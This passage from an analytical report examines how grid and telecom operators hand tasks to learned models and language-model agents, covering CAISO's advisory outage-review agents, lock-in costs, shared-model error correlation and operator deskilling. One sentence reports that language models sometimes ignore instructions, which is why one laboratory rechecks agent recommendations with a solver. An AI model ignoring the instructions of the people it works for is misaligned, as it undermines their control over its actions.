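ERCOT, PJM and CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, have each described their work with learned models, and none reports a model that sends instructions to power plants without review. ERCOT lists learned optimal power flow only as a potential use. Its current software for optimal power flow with failure checks is so slow that ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time, and a learned model might let it study more cases.

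Research groups are still testing whether learned commitment works well enough. EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, ran a public contest from November 2025 to March 2026 in which participants trained models to choose which plants should run, using realistic scenarios based on Ireland's grid. In slides for a webinar a few days before the contest closed, EPRI (2026) still called it an open question whether such models could save computing time and remain accurate.

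PJM came closest to using a learned model for an emergency. During a violent windstorm in 2022, it ordered the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers in advance because further failures could have caused a cascading blackout. PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but 16 transmission elements were already out and PJM had to guard against 10 further failures. Its researchers later combined an optimisation program, which calculated how much demand to cut, with a learned model that proposed which local lines to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before sending it out.

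Outside the control rooms of the large system operators, some utilities report letting software act by itself, though *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes utilities as still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. In the review's one example of a system that acts on its own conclusions, Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 minutes of outage, or about 90 minutes per outage.

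Stewart and colleagues credit part of this to automatic rerouting of power around faults. They do not separate the outages that rerouting prevented from those that crews prevented by replacing transformers, and conventional automation can also reroute power on local grids. Entergy's figures, which come from the company and the trade press, are therefore good evidence for learned prediction but weaker evidence that a learned model is choosing how to switch the grid.

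The same review lists products for sale, including a tool from Google's Tapestry project under the heading "autonomous grid control". A listing does not show that any operator is using the product. The analyst firm Verdantix also finds, in its *Market Insight*, that adoption is growing in forecasting, equipment monitoring and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

### Models that flag problems

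Some learned models only flag unusual data for a person to review. ERCOT is developing one to check its market after the fact. Most strange prices in that market come from wrong inputs to the dispatch program. The fixed rules ERCOT now uses to find these errors are slow and have left some undetected for more than six months. The new tool would examine the same inputs and prices with statistical tests and several learned models.

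The US grid operator PJM abandoned two projects that used learned models to detect anomalies. One looked for abnormal bids in a financial market linked to the grid, after a member's default caused large losses. The model could show that a bid differed from the others but not that anything was wrong with it, and PJM had no procedure for following up. Changes in the market's data also kept breaking the displays. The other project looked for odd patterns in demand at individual points on the grid. It clearly showed a storm moving across an area, but gave operators no guidance on how to respond.

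Both models detected what they were meant to detect. As with the interchange forecast, the obstacle was the work surrounding the models, and PJM could easily drop them because no daily task relied on them.

### Language-model agents at CAISO

CAISO's review of outage requests is the most substantial live use of language-model agents on a grid. Plant and line owners must ask permission before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. Staff check that each request is complete, that it is consistent with the grid model, and that the rest of the grid can manage without the equipment. Approved requests then feed into market and reliability studies, so a mistake can carry through to real-time operation. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, where staff must check every item because a single error can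 have serious consequences.

CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that in this role it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day, and that the reviews take around 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the agents, so this is a vendor's account, although it is based on a conference panel where CAISO presented its own results.

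The system divides the work among several agents. Each night, one reviews the next day's requests, compares them with past ones, checks the grid modelling and likely market effects, and writes a report flagging anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change and alerts staff to new risks. Khuhro says the nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and that looking up a procedure or circuit diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes.

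CAISO's project was still a prototype when Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote about it, using data up to July 2025, and users would begin to test it by the end of that year. By the time of the 2026 panel, it was in production. In both accounts, the agents only advise, and people make the final decision.

The agents still influence which requests get careful attention, because a reviewer who starts the day with a list of flagged requests will probably look hardest at those. The most serious error would be failing to flag a dangerous request. When audience members asked how to test for missed events, the panellists recommended comparing the agents with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. Reviewers can only provide that defence if they continue to examine unflagged requests properly. Khuhro reports the time saved, but not how many problems the agents miss or how often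 reviewers overrule them.

### Assistants for alarms, manuals and studies

Other language-model tools for grid operators are at an earlier stage. EPRI offers an alarm assistant, aLLarMa, as a free demonstration. A user can ask in plain English which alarms concern voltage, or which keep switching on and off, and the program returns a table and an explanation. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggestions for what to do. EPRI keeps the grid data separate from the language model and claims that this eliminates made-up answers, but its slides include no test results to support the claim. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a similar alarm dashboard, which a US national laboratory built around a model that runs on the operator's own computers.

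EPRI is also developing Raphson, a set of agents that run engineering studies. An engineer states a goal and approves a plan, and the agents then set up simulations, fix simple errors and write a report. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that call a conventional power-flow solver and repeat the failure checks on any action they recommend. According to Khuhro, the laboratory took this precaution because language models invent types of data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions. A solver can catch a recommendation that would overload a line, but not one based on out-of-date measurements, because it would use the same measurements.

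Two further tools help staff find information. PJM tested a chatbot that searches its manuals and market rules, and judged it imperfect but potentially very useful. Southern California Edison has a chatbot that draws on equipment manuals and live data to help the engineers who run its communication network. According to Stewart and colleagues, it also helps to train new operators. These operators would be among the people who had to work without it if it were removed.

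Reading text has proved harder to automate where each error matters. PJM tried using learned models to read outage tickets and determine whether an owner was about to switch on new equipment. Doing this by hand is slow and prone to mistakes, and one of the models performed reasonably well. But each company writes its tickets differently, so the text had to be prepared separately for each one, and PJM decided to leave this critical task to people. The experiments used older methods than today's language models, so the result might be different now.

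### What "Level 4" means in telecom networks

Telecom companies rate their automation on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association. The scale runs from Level 0, where people operate and maintain the network by hand with some help from monitoring tools, to Level 5, where the network is fully autonomous. At Level 4, software predicts problems, chooses a response that serves goals set by the operator, carries it out and adjusts to the result, all without waiting for a person. Below Level 4, automation mostly follows steps people defined in advance, so even a company at Level 3 may leave few decisions to learned models.

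A company can be at different levels in different domains, such as its mobile radio network and its internet backbone, and for different processes within each, such as handling faults or setting up new services. Software might diagnose and fix radio faults on its own while engineers still plan every change to the backbone. Companies therefore claim Level 4 for a particular domain or task. In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certificates for progress towards Level 4.

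Companies claim much less autonomy for their operations as a whole. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for a March 2026 report, and 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 and acknowledges that its evaluation tool is too subjective.

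A study by the consulting firm Accenture, also cited by Fierce Network, found 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. That leaves at most 21% at Level 2 or higher, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's findings. The studies may have covered different companies or applied the levels differently.

In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells automation software, says that operators publicly place themselves between Levels 3 and 4. He says one very large North American carrier privately admits it is between Levels 1 and 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argues that automating a single function shouldn't count as Level 4. Both have an interest in persuading operators that they need more automation, but operators have an equally clear incentive to exaggerate how automated they are.

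China Mobile reports that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut the staff effort for back-office operation and maintenance by more than 30%, and the average time to resolve faults and complaints by 30%. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, Telkomsel reported a 6% reduction in repair time and 12.6% less lost wireless traffic.

T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. Engineers are unlikely to have approved that many changes one by one, so this is a fairly clear case of software acting alone. It is unclear from Saw's remark whether learned models or fixed rules chose the changes.

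### Who splits the traffic?

Fault repair and antenna settings affect how well a network carries traffic, but neither is traffic engineering. The evidence so far suggests that conventional programs still handle traffic engineering in production, both at LinkedIn and at the large operators that Perry and colleagues described in 2023.

DOTE, Teal, FIGRET, Geminet and LMTE are research systems whose published results come from recorded or synthetic traffic. Good results on recorded traffic don't show how well a model performs when its routing decisions affect what users send next, or when an engineer makes an unannounced change to the network.

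A cloud company could also replace the demand forecast its solver uses with a learned one. People outside the company would notice no difference, so public accounts of the solver aren't enough to rule out a learned forecast. TM Forum found that telecom companies' second priority for autonomy, after mobile radio, was the IP network, which carries internet traffic, so more of these decisions may move to software in the next few years.

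The main cases compare as follows. "Own claim" marks results for which the operator is the only source.

| Operator | Task | Degree of automation | Status | Date of account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Battery energy and large flexible loads | Learned forecast | Live, for staff to view | August 2025 | ERCOT |
| ERCOT | Finding wrong inputs behind strange prices | Flags problems | In development | August 2025 | ERCOT |
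| ERCOT | Optimal power flow with failure checks | Solver now, learned answer possible | Idea only | August 2025 | ERCOT |
| PJM | Power exchanged with neighbours | Learned forecast | Dropped after tests | 2024 | Walter and colleagues |
| PJM | Choosing which lines to disconnect in an emergency | Learned answer with operator check | Research | 2024 | Walter and colleagues |
| CAISO | Reviewing outage requests | Language-model agents | Live, advisory | 2026 | Khuhro (vendor) |
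| Entergy Louisiana | Predicting transformer failures | Learned forecast, some automatic switching | Live, own claim | September 2025 | Stewart and colleagues |
| China Mobile | Work of network operations centres | Level 4, method unspecified | Live, own claim | March 2026 | Fierce Network |
| Telkomsel | Predicting network problems | Learned forecast | Trial, own claim | March 2026 | Fierce Network |
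| LinkedIn | Splitting traffic among paths | Conventional program | Live | 2025 | Kumar and Abdul |
| Microsoft | Splitting traffic among paths | Learned answer (DOTE) | Research on past traffic | 2023 | Perry and colleagues |

### How much would operators miss the models now?

Learned models probably decide very little in dispatch and traffic engineering themselves. If every learned model in the table stopped tonight, ERCOT's dispatch program and LinkedIn's controller would both keep running, though ERCOT's staff would lose a useful view of the batteries. An operator whose dispatch program takes a learned demand forecast would be affected more, because it would need another forecast immediately. The adoption surveys did not measure how much worse its dispatch would become, which would depend on the quality of the replacement.

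The effect would be larger in the work around dispatch. At CAISO, removing the agents would bring back at most the 40 hours of daily review that analysts did before, a full day's work for five people. CAISO could manage that today if those analysts are still there and still know the work, and Khuhro reports no staff cuts. If China Mobile's figures are right and it moved or dismissed the people whose work it saved, it no longer has the staff to return to its old methods quickly. A company that overstates its automation depends on it less than it reports, because its engineers are still doing the work.

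This account is least complete for purchased software. Stewart and colleagues note that small utilities tend to buy products that already contain learned models, and often lack the bargaining power to have a vendor change them. Vendors are adding such features to energy management systems and other control-room software. The features' capabilities vary by product, according to CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a group at Idaho National Laboratory. A utility can therefore come to rely on a learned model through a software update, with no project, pilot or decision to report in a survey.

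## Why does each delegation look sensible, and do the sensible steps add up?

Operators usually have good reasons for handing a task, or part of a decision, to a learned model, and they decide on one model at a time. Even if each choice is sound, an operator can end up with a set of models that costs far more to remove than anyone estimated. A related problem arises when many operators rely on the same model.

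### Why operators delegate

The usual argument for delegation starts with operators' workload. In 2021, E&E News reported that researchers at RTE, EPRI and other organisations had warned that grids full of renewable plants, car chargers and customers' own generators would become too complex and fast-moving for people to follow. Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI said operators were "already stretched to the limit". MISO, whose grid covers 15 central US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, had to choose each day among 6,726 generating plants while respecting about 15,000 restrictions on power flows. Its software took around two hours to do this. Owners of gas plants may wait to buy fuel until they know their plants will run, so the delay left them little time to buy it.

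MISO was testing HIPPO, a system meant to cut the two hours to 20 minutes by running several solution algorithms in parallel on fast computers.

A faster solver is less help when the problem is a shortage of staff. CAISO's outage reviews, for example, used to take around 40 hours of analysts' time a day. Analysts at the New York Power Authority received hundreds of alerts a day about equipment faults and possible intrusions, and the authority hoped that software could pick out the most urgent. But short-staffed operators find it harder to look after a model, as PJM did with its interchange forecaster, and busy control-room staff may stop practising the old way of working.

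The savings from delegating a task to software are easy to put in a proposal. In a 2025 article, RAND, a US research organisation, describes modelling one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Software that moved consumption to cheaper hours had little effect on prices but prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, so an operator that ran such a study first could leave it out.

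The operator can also begin with a trial and stop it if the results are poor, as PJM did several times. Stopping is easy at that stage because the old method is still in use. After a successful trial, the operator may reassign the people who ran the old method, cancel the old software and connect other programs to the model's output. These changes make the model much harder to remove, even if the model itself hasn't changed since the trial.

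### The cost of undoing five delegations

A careful proposer allows for the possibility of removal, and recommends a model if

savings > installation cost + chance of removal × cost of removing this model alone

This rule works well for a model unconnected to any other, but models often come to rely on each other. For example, an operator might use the output of its learned demand forecaster to train a model that proposes plant schedules. If the operator removes the forecaster, the scheduling model receives forecasts with a different pattern of errors, and engineers have to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

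In a simple illustration, each delegation costs 1 million to undo alone, and every pair of models that rely on each other adds another 1 million. If every new model becomes tied to all the earlier ones, the costs grow like this:

| Delegation | Cost its proposer counts (millions) | New pairs | Cost it really adds (millions) | Cost of undoing everything (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
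| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3rd | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4th | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 5th | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

The removal costs in the five proposals add up to 5 million, but undoing all five delegations costs 15 million. In general, n delegations cost n + n(n − 1)/2 million to undo, so ten cost 55 million. The fifth delegation also makes the earlier ones more expensive to remove. Removing only the first model now costs 5 million because it has four partners, although its proposer correctly estimated 1 million at the time.

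Whether this should have stopped anyone depends on the savings and on the chance of removal. Suppose each model saves 2 million after its installation cost, and there is an even chance that the operator will one day have to remove them all, perhaps because of a new law or a security flaw. Each proposer subtracts 0.5 million in expected removal costs, expects a gain of 1.5 million, and recommends going ahead. For the operator as a whole, however, the fifth model adds 2 million in savings and 2.5 million in expected removal costs, a loss of 0.5 million. Four models together have an expected gain of 8 − 5 = 3 million, seven break even, and ten have an expected loss of 7.5 million, even though each of the ten proposals projected a gain.

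With a 5% chance of removal, the fifth model adds 0.25 million in expected removal costs and is clearly worth having. The number of pairs matters just as much. If each model relies only on the one before it, five models have four pairs and cost 9 million to remove. If engineers keep the models separate, removal costs 5 million and the proposers are right. So an operator can safely ignore the pairs when it has few of them or is very unlikely to need to remove the models. It can only tell which case applies if someone keeps a list of which models use each other's output, and a team that proposes a single model has little reason to keep one.

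### Increasing returns

An operator may stay with a model because of removal costs, but also because a method often gets better as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses how users choose between rival technologies that improve with adoption. It shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily get it out. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), stresses that this can happen even if every individual choice is perfectly rational.

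The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a particular track width if the lines it connects to use the same one. A learned model would gain from being used, because engineers correct its errors, staff write procedures for it and the vendor adds features that customers ask for, while the alternative gets none of this attention.

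Choosing whichever option saves more each year can save less overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. A learned model saves an operator 3 million in its first year, and its annual saving grows by 0.2 million with each further year of use. A better solver would save 2 million in its first year, and its annual saving would grow by 0.6 million with each further year of use. Neither improves while it is unused. Every year the operator picks the option that would save more that year, so it always picks the learned model and saves 39 million over ten years. The solver would have saved 47 million. Switching also looks worse as time passes, because the model's advantage over the unused solver grows from 1 million in the first year to 2 million in the sixth.

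Ignoring increasing returns is a mistake here because the solver improves faster. If both methods improved at the same rate, choosing the better one each year would also give the best total. In practice, the operator doesn't know the rates in advance, but it can learn something about them by continuing to develop the alternative on a small scale, as research on faster solvers has done for traffic engineering.

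### The value of keeping a choice open

Not knowing how a model will turn out is a reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out for projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. A decision-maker who may soon learn more should count losing the choice as a reason against going ahead. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and describes it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to a similar idea in the theory of business investment.

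For a learned model, the irreversible step is often dismantling the old method rather than switching on the new one. Suppose a model is equally likely to gain the operator 1 million a year for ten years or lose it 0.6 million a year. If the operator dismantles the old method at once, its expected gain over the ten years is (10 − 6)/2 = 2 million, so the project looks sensible.

The operator could instead spend 0.2 million to keep the old method ready for the first year, and go back to it if the model turns out to be bad. It then gains 9.8 million in the good case and loses 0.8 million in the bad one. The average is a gain of 4.5 million, which is 2.5 million more than it would expect without keeping the old method.

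According to the OECD, this value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. If any of these conditions is missing, an operator can correctly leave the value out of its calculation. ERCOT's battery forecast appears to be reversible, since staff could work without it tomorrow. Waiting can also do harm. If the present method is too slow for gas plants to buy fuel in time, a year's delay prolongs that problem by a year.

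A year of ordinary operation shows an operator little about how a learned system handles emergencies. A one-year trial has a 90% chance of missing a storm that comes on average once in ten years. E&E News reported that in a competition to run a simulated grid, learned systems eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably have solved. An operator that keeps the old method for a quiet year and then dismantles it has paid for a fallback but removed it before learning how the model performs in an emergency. It could learn more in the same year by testing the model on recorded or simulated storms.

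### RAND's simulated grid

The examples so far concern a single operator. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines what happens to a whole grid as more of the companies on it adopt AI. It adapts a game that Wang, Du and colleagues designed to coordinate a small grid even when some communication links fail (*Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization With Resiliency Against Network Anomaly*, 2019).

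Wang and colleagues tested their version with 15 generators and 15 load aggregators, which are companies that manage the flexible consumption of many customers. Each generator chooses how much to produce, and each aggregator chooses how many loads to serve. Their payoffs are

generator: −(cost of production) − λ × |imbalance|

aggregator: benefit of consumption − λ × |imbalance|

where the imbalance is the gap between the grid's total generation and its total consumption plus losses, and λ is a large number that makes any gap expensive for everyone. The score for the whole grid is the sum of all benefits, minus all production costs, minus the same penalty.

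This game is designed so that when one player changes its action, its own payoff and the grid's score change by exactly the same amount. Any change that helps the player therefore also helps the grid. The players can still do badly if they reach a state that none of them can improve alone, or if they make mistakes.

At each step, one randomly chosen player updates its action, picking each option with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), so the rules allow mistakes. The player picks at random when T is zero and almost always picks the best option when T is very large. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of the grid reaching its best possible score approaches 1 as T grows.

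At any lower T, the number of options affects how often a player makes mistakes. If a player has one good option and is a thousandth as likely to choose each bad one, it makes a mistake about 1% of the time with 10 bad options. With 1,000, it makes a mistake half the time, although its judgement of each option is no worse.

Tapia and colleagues divided the players into those with AI and those without, and tested four possible advantages of AI separately:

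- a wider choice, in which players with AI consider every possible action and the others consider only actions close to their current one;
- faster decisions, so that players with AI update more often;
- more reliable communication, with half the risk of losing the link;
- better selection, which means a higher T.

The advantage went to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generators and the same number of aggregators, or to only generators or only aggregators. Each combination ran 50 times for 1,000 steps.

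Of the four advantages of using AI, only the wider choice caused trouble. When one player of each type used AI with this advantage, the grid slowly approached its best state. When a few more did, it got there faster and mostly stayed. As adoption spread further, more and more runs fell into a much worse state. With the other three advantages, the grid quickly rose to a stable score at every level of adoption.

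A large mistake explains the fall. If a generator that can choose any output drops from 80 MW to 10 MW, and the other players can each move by only 5 MW per turn, they need 14 turns to fill the gap and may make further mistakes in the meantime. A generator that can move by only 5 MW can't cause such a gap, and the next suitable player can correct its error at once.

Still, giving a few players more freedom helped. The grid's best score is near zero, and the bad state scores around −4.5 million. When Tapia and colleagues restricted all players to nearby actions, the score settled at about −970,000. When a few players had the wider choice, it reached about −15,000.

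These results are weak evidence about learned models, because no model in the game learns anything and "AI" is only a label for players with different settings. The same fall occurred in the baseline, where Tapia and colleagues tried to reproduce the original game without AI players. In that game every player has the full range of actions, and no run that reached the bad state recovered. Adding AI players with a wider choice of actions therefore moves the game back towards its original rules. The likely cause of the fall is that players choose from a wide range of actions and make errors, whether they are learned models, ordinary programs or people.

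Wang and colleagues reported that their grid settled close to its final score after about 50 steps, without a second, much worse state. Tapia and colleagues, who only partly reproduced the original study, could not match this result and suggest that different starting conditions, parameters or methods might be responsible. They present their paper as exploratory, and it has not been formally peer reviewed. It tests one algorithm in a model where no line can overload and no failure can cascade.

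In the game, the players without AI steadied the grid because they could make only small mistakes. RAND's own article about the study gives a more dramatic explanation, in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but no player in the game tries to interpret anything.

The practical lesson is to limit how far one automated decision can move the grid. In Texas, ERCOT's dispatch program already does this for power plants by accounting for how much each can change its output in five minutes. ERCOT can also instruct many plants at once, and Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority with this power might get their simulated grid out of the bad state. They also recommend human oversight, which may well be wise, but their simulations did not test it.

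### When many operators rely on the same model

In RAND's game, each player makes its own mistakes, but operators that buy the same model may make the same mistake at the same moment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a better shared tool can make everyone worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that both can buy.

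Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that level, both would hire better people on average if each used its own ranking. When they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up on the same flawed list, whereas a separate ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

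Grid operators don't compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But their errors do add up when they share an interconnected grid and count on help from their neighbours. If N operators each have a typical forecast error of e megawatts, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical combined error is

e × √(N + N(N − 1)r)

For ten operators, this gives:

| Forecasts | Typical error of each (MW) | Correlation | Typical combined error (MW) |
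|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with unrelated errors | 100 | 0 | 316 |
| Separate, with partly shared errors | 100 | 0.5 | 742 |
| One shared model, with identical errors | 60 | 1 | 600 |

Each operator that switches to the shared model cuts its own forecast error by 40%, so each switch looks sensible. Whether the operators' combined error also falls depends on how independent their old forecasts were. It falls if their old errors were already half shared, but nearly doubles if those errors were unrelated. In the second case, when one operator runs short of power, the neighbours that would otherwise have helped are short too.

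They were probably not very independent, because neighbouring operators face the same weather and often use the same public weather forecasts. Learned weather models are not very independent of one another either. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from an energy trading company, compared ten learned models with very different designs. For a standard measure of air pressure patterns, all ten shared about half of the variance in their errors one day ahead, and about 60% five days ahead. Buying from different vendors may therefore protect operators less than it seems to. However, all ten models started from the same weather data, and the study left out conventional physics-based forecasts, so it doesn't show that learned models share more of their errors than conventional ones do.

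Extreme weather is a greater concern. Garg and colleagues show mathematically that models trained on past data underestimate record-breaking extremes, and that the error grows in proportion to how far the weather exceeds the record. They found this pattern in tests that included the Texas freeze of 2021 and a severe North American winter storm in 2022. If models underestimated a cold spell, demand forecasts would be too low across a whole region at once, when operators have the least spare capacity.

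Even an accurate shared forecast can cause problems if everyone acts on it. ERCOT bases large customers' transmission charges on how much electricity they use in the four peak intervals between June and September, so customers try to predict those intervals and use less electricity during them. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with data from ERCOT's peak days.

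Suppose demand is 1,100 MW at 5 p.m., of which 100 MW is flexible, and 1,050 MW at 6 p.m. If every flexible customer sees the same forecast and shifts that use to 6 p.m., demand in that hour rises to 1,150 MW, higher than the original peak. If only a quarter of the flexible demand moves, demand is 1,075 MW in both hours.

In the simulations, customers who responded to the average of others' past behaviour reliably lowered the peak. Customers who responded only to others' latest actions sometimes raised it when capacity was tight. Zhang and colleagues also found that a shared signal could make customers herd, while varied signals, or signals that allowed for customers' reactions, lowered the peak further. They write that ERCOT's peak has become harder to forecast since 2024 because more batteries and customers now respond to it. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) describes a related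 risk that, like herding, can arise without a learned model. Water heaters and other appliances under distributed control can synchronise and destabilise a grid unless engineers design against it.

Language models also share errors, which could matter for agents that review outages or alarms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. Each user still has an incentive to pick the most capable model. According to the paper, it is an open question whether this pattern holds outside finance.

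Raghavan, who co-wrote the hiring theorem, and Hedden are less worried about shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they argue that most of the common objections fail, and that faults can be easier to find when everyone uses one algorithm. They accept that a single algorithm wastes the information a varied set would provide. They propose combining the varied algorithms into one shared ensemble, which can do at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether this is always practical.

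Operators can easily combine forecasts by averaging them, as ERCOT does with its seven battery models. The gain depends on how different the models are. Averaging N equally good models whose errors have correlation r is worth as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between language models that forecast world events, and estimated that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones; this formula gives 1.2. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, such as underestimating record cold. To cover those errors, operators need reserves or a forecast that doesn't depend on the same past data.

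## What happens to the old way of working while the model runs?

An operator that hands a task to a learned model often keeps the old method as a fallback, but the fallback can get worse while nobody uses it. People lose practice, new records no longer show how the work goes without the model, and other software comes to rely on the model's output. Very little of the evidence for these changes comes directly from grid or network operators who use learned models. Most is by analogy with pilots, doctors and older automation, and some of the claims rest on argument alone.

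### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the argument that much of the later research starts from. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, including taking control when the automation fails. Something else has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, yet she has spent most of her time watching the automation.

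Bainbridge, a psychologist, was mainly concerned with process plants. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps. Without practice, the same operator may overshoot repeatedly, and she will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from her own corrections. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A dispatcher who has to balance a grid by hand after a sudden failure doesn't have that time to prepare.

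A fallback that works well in a model's third year may fail in its fifteenth. The first people to supervise an automatic system used to do its job by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that such systems depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

Bainbridge also doubted that people can supervise automation well. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. An operator is in this position when she uses a learned model because no solver is fast enough.

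Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by studies of plant operators and pilots. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same problems persisted.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they supervise automation for most of a flight and have to take over at short notice. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

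The pilots still flew quite well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practised with all the flying aids off. During arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes when flying by hand, compared with 2% when using the autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. None of them still practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed that exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed it until the stall warning went off.

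A dispatcher's work is more like navigation and fault-finding than like steering, so the pilots' weaker results are the relevant ones. They don't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same people. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation among them. With 16 pilots, it is hard to say whether the mind-wandering caused the errors or the errors caused the mind-wandering.

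*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a larger study in which Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience did.

### Doctors who worked with a learned model

Pilots' automation is mostly conventional, so the closest evidence on learned models comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

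Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a program to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

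Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the drop. The centres switched the program on and off by date, so the doctors still did 47% of the later examinations without it. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect overreliance, in which doctors who are used to prompts become less focused without them.

A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the doctors' detection rate, both with and without the software. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had it, though this difference could be chance. If they had only become worse at working alone,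 one would expect the rate with the software to be at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for workload.

By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes Okumura and colleagues' findings on the same kind of program as reassuring.

### What carries over to a control room?

Practice can restore lost skill, but it does less to correct overreliance, in which someone who is still competent defers to a tool. Reviewing earlier research, Gan and Gan report that people, including experts, follow a tool's wrong advice and miss problems it doesn't flag, and that training and instructions have not prevented this. The agents that review CAISO's outage requests could lead to the same overreliance.

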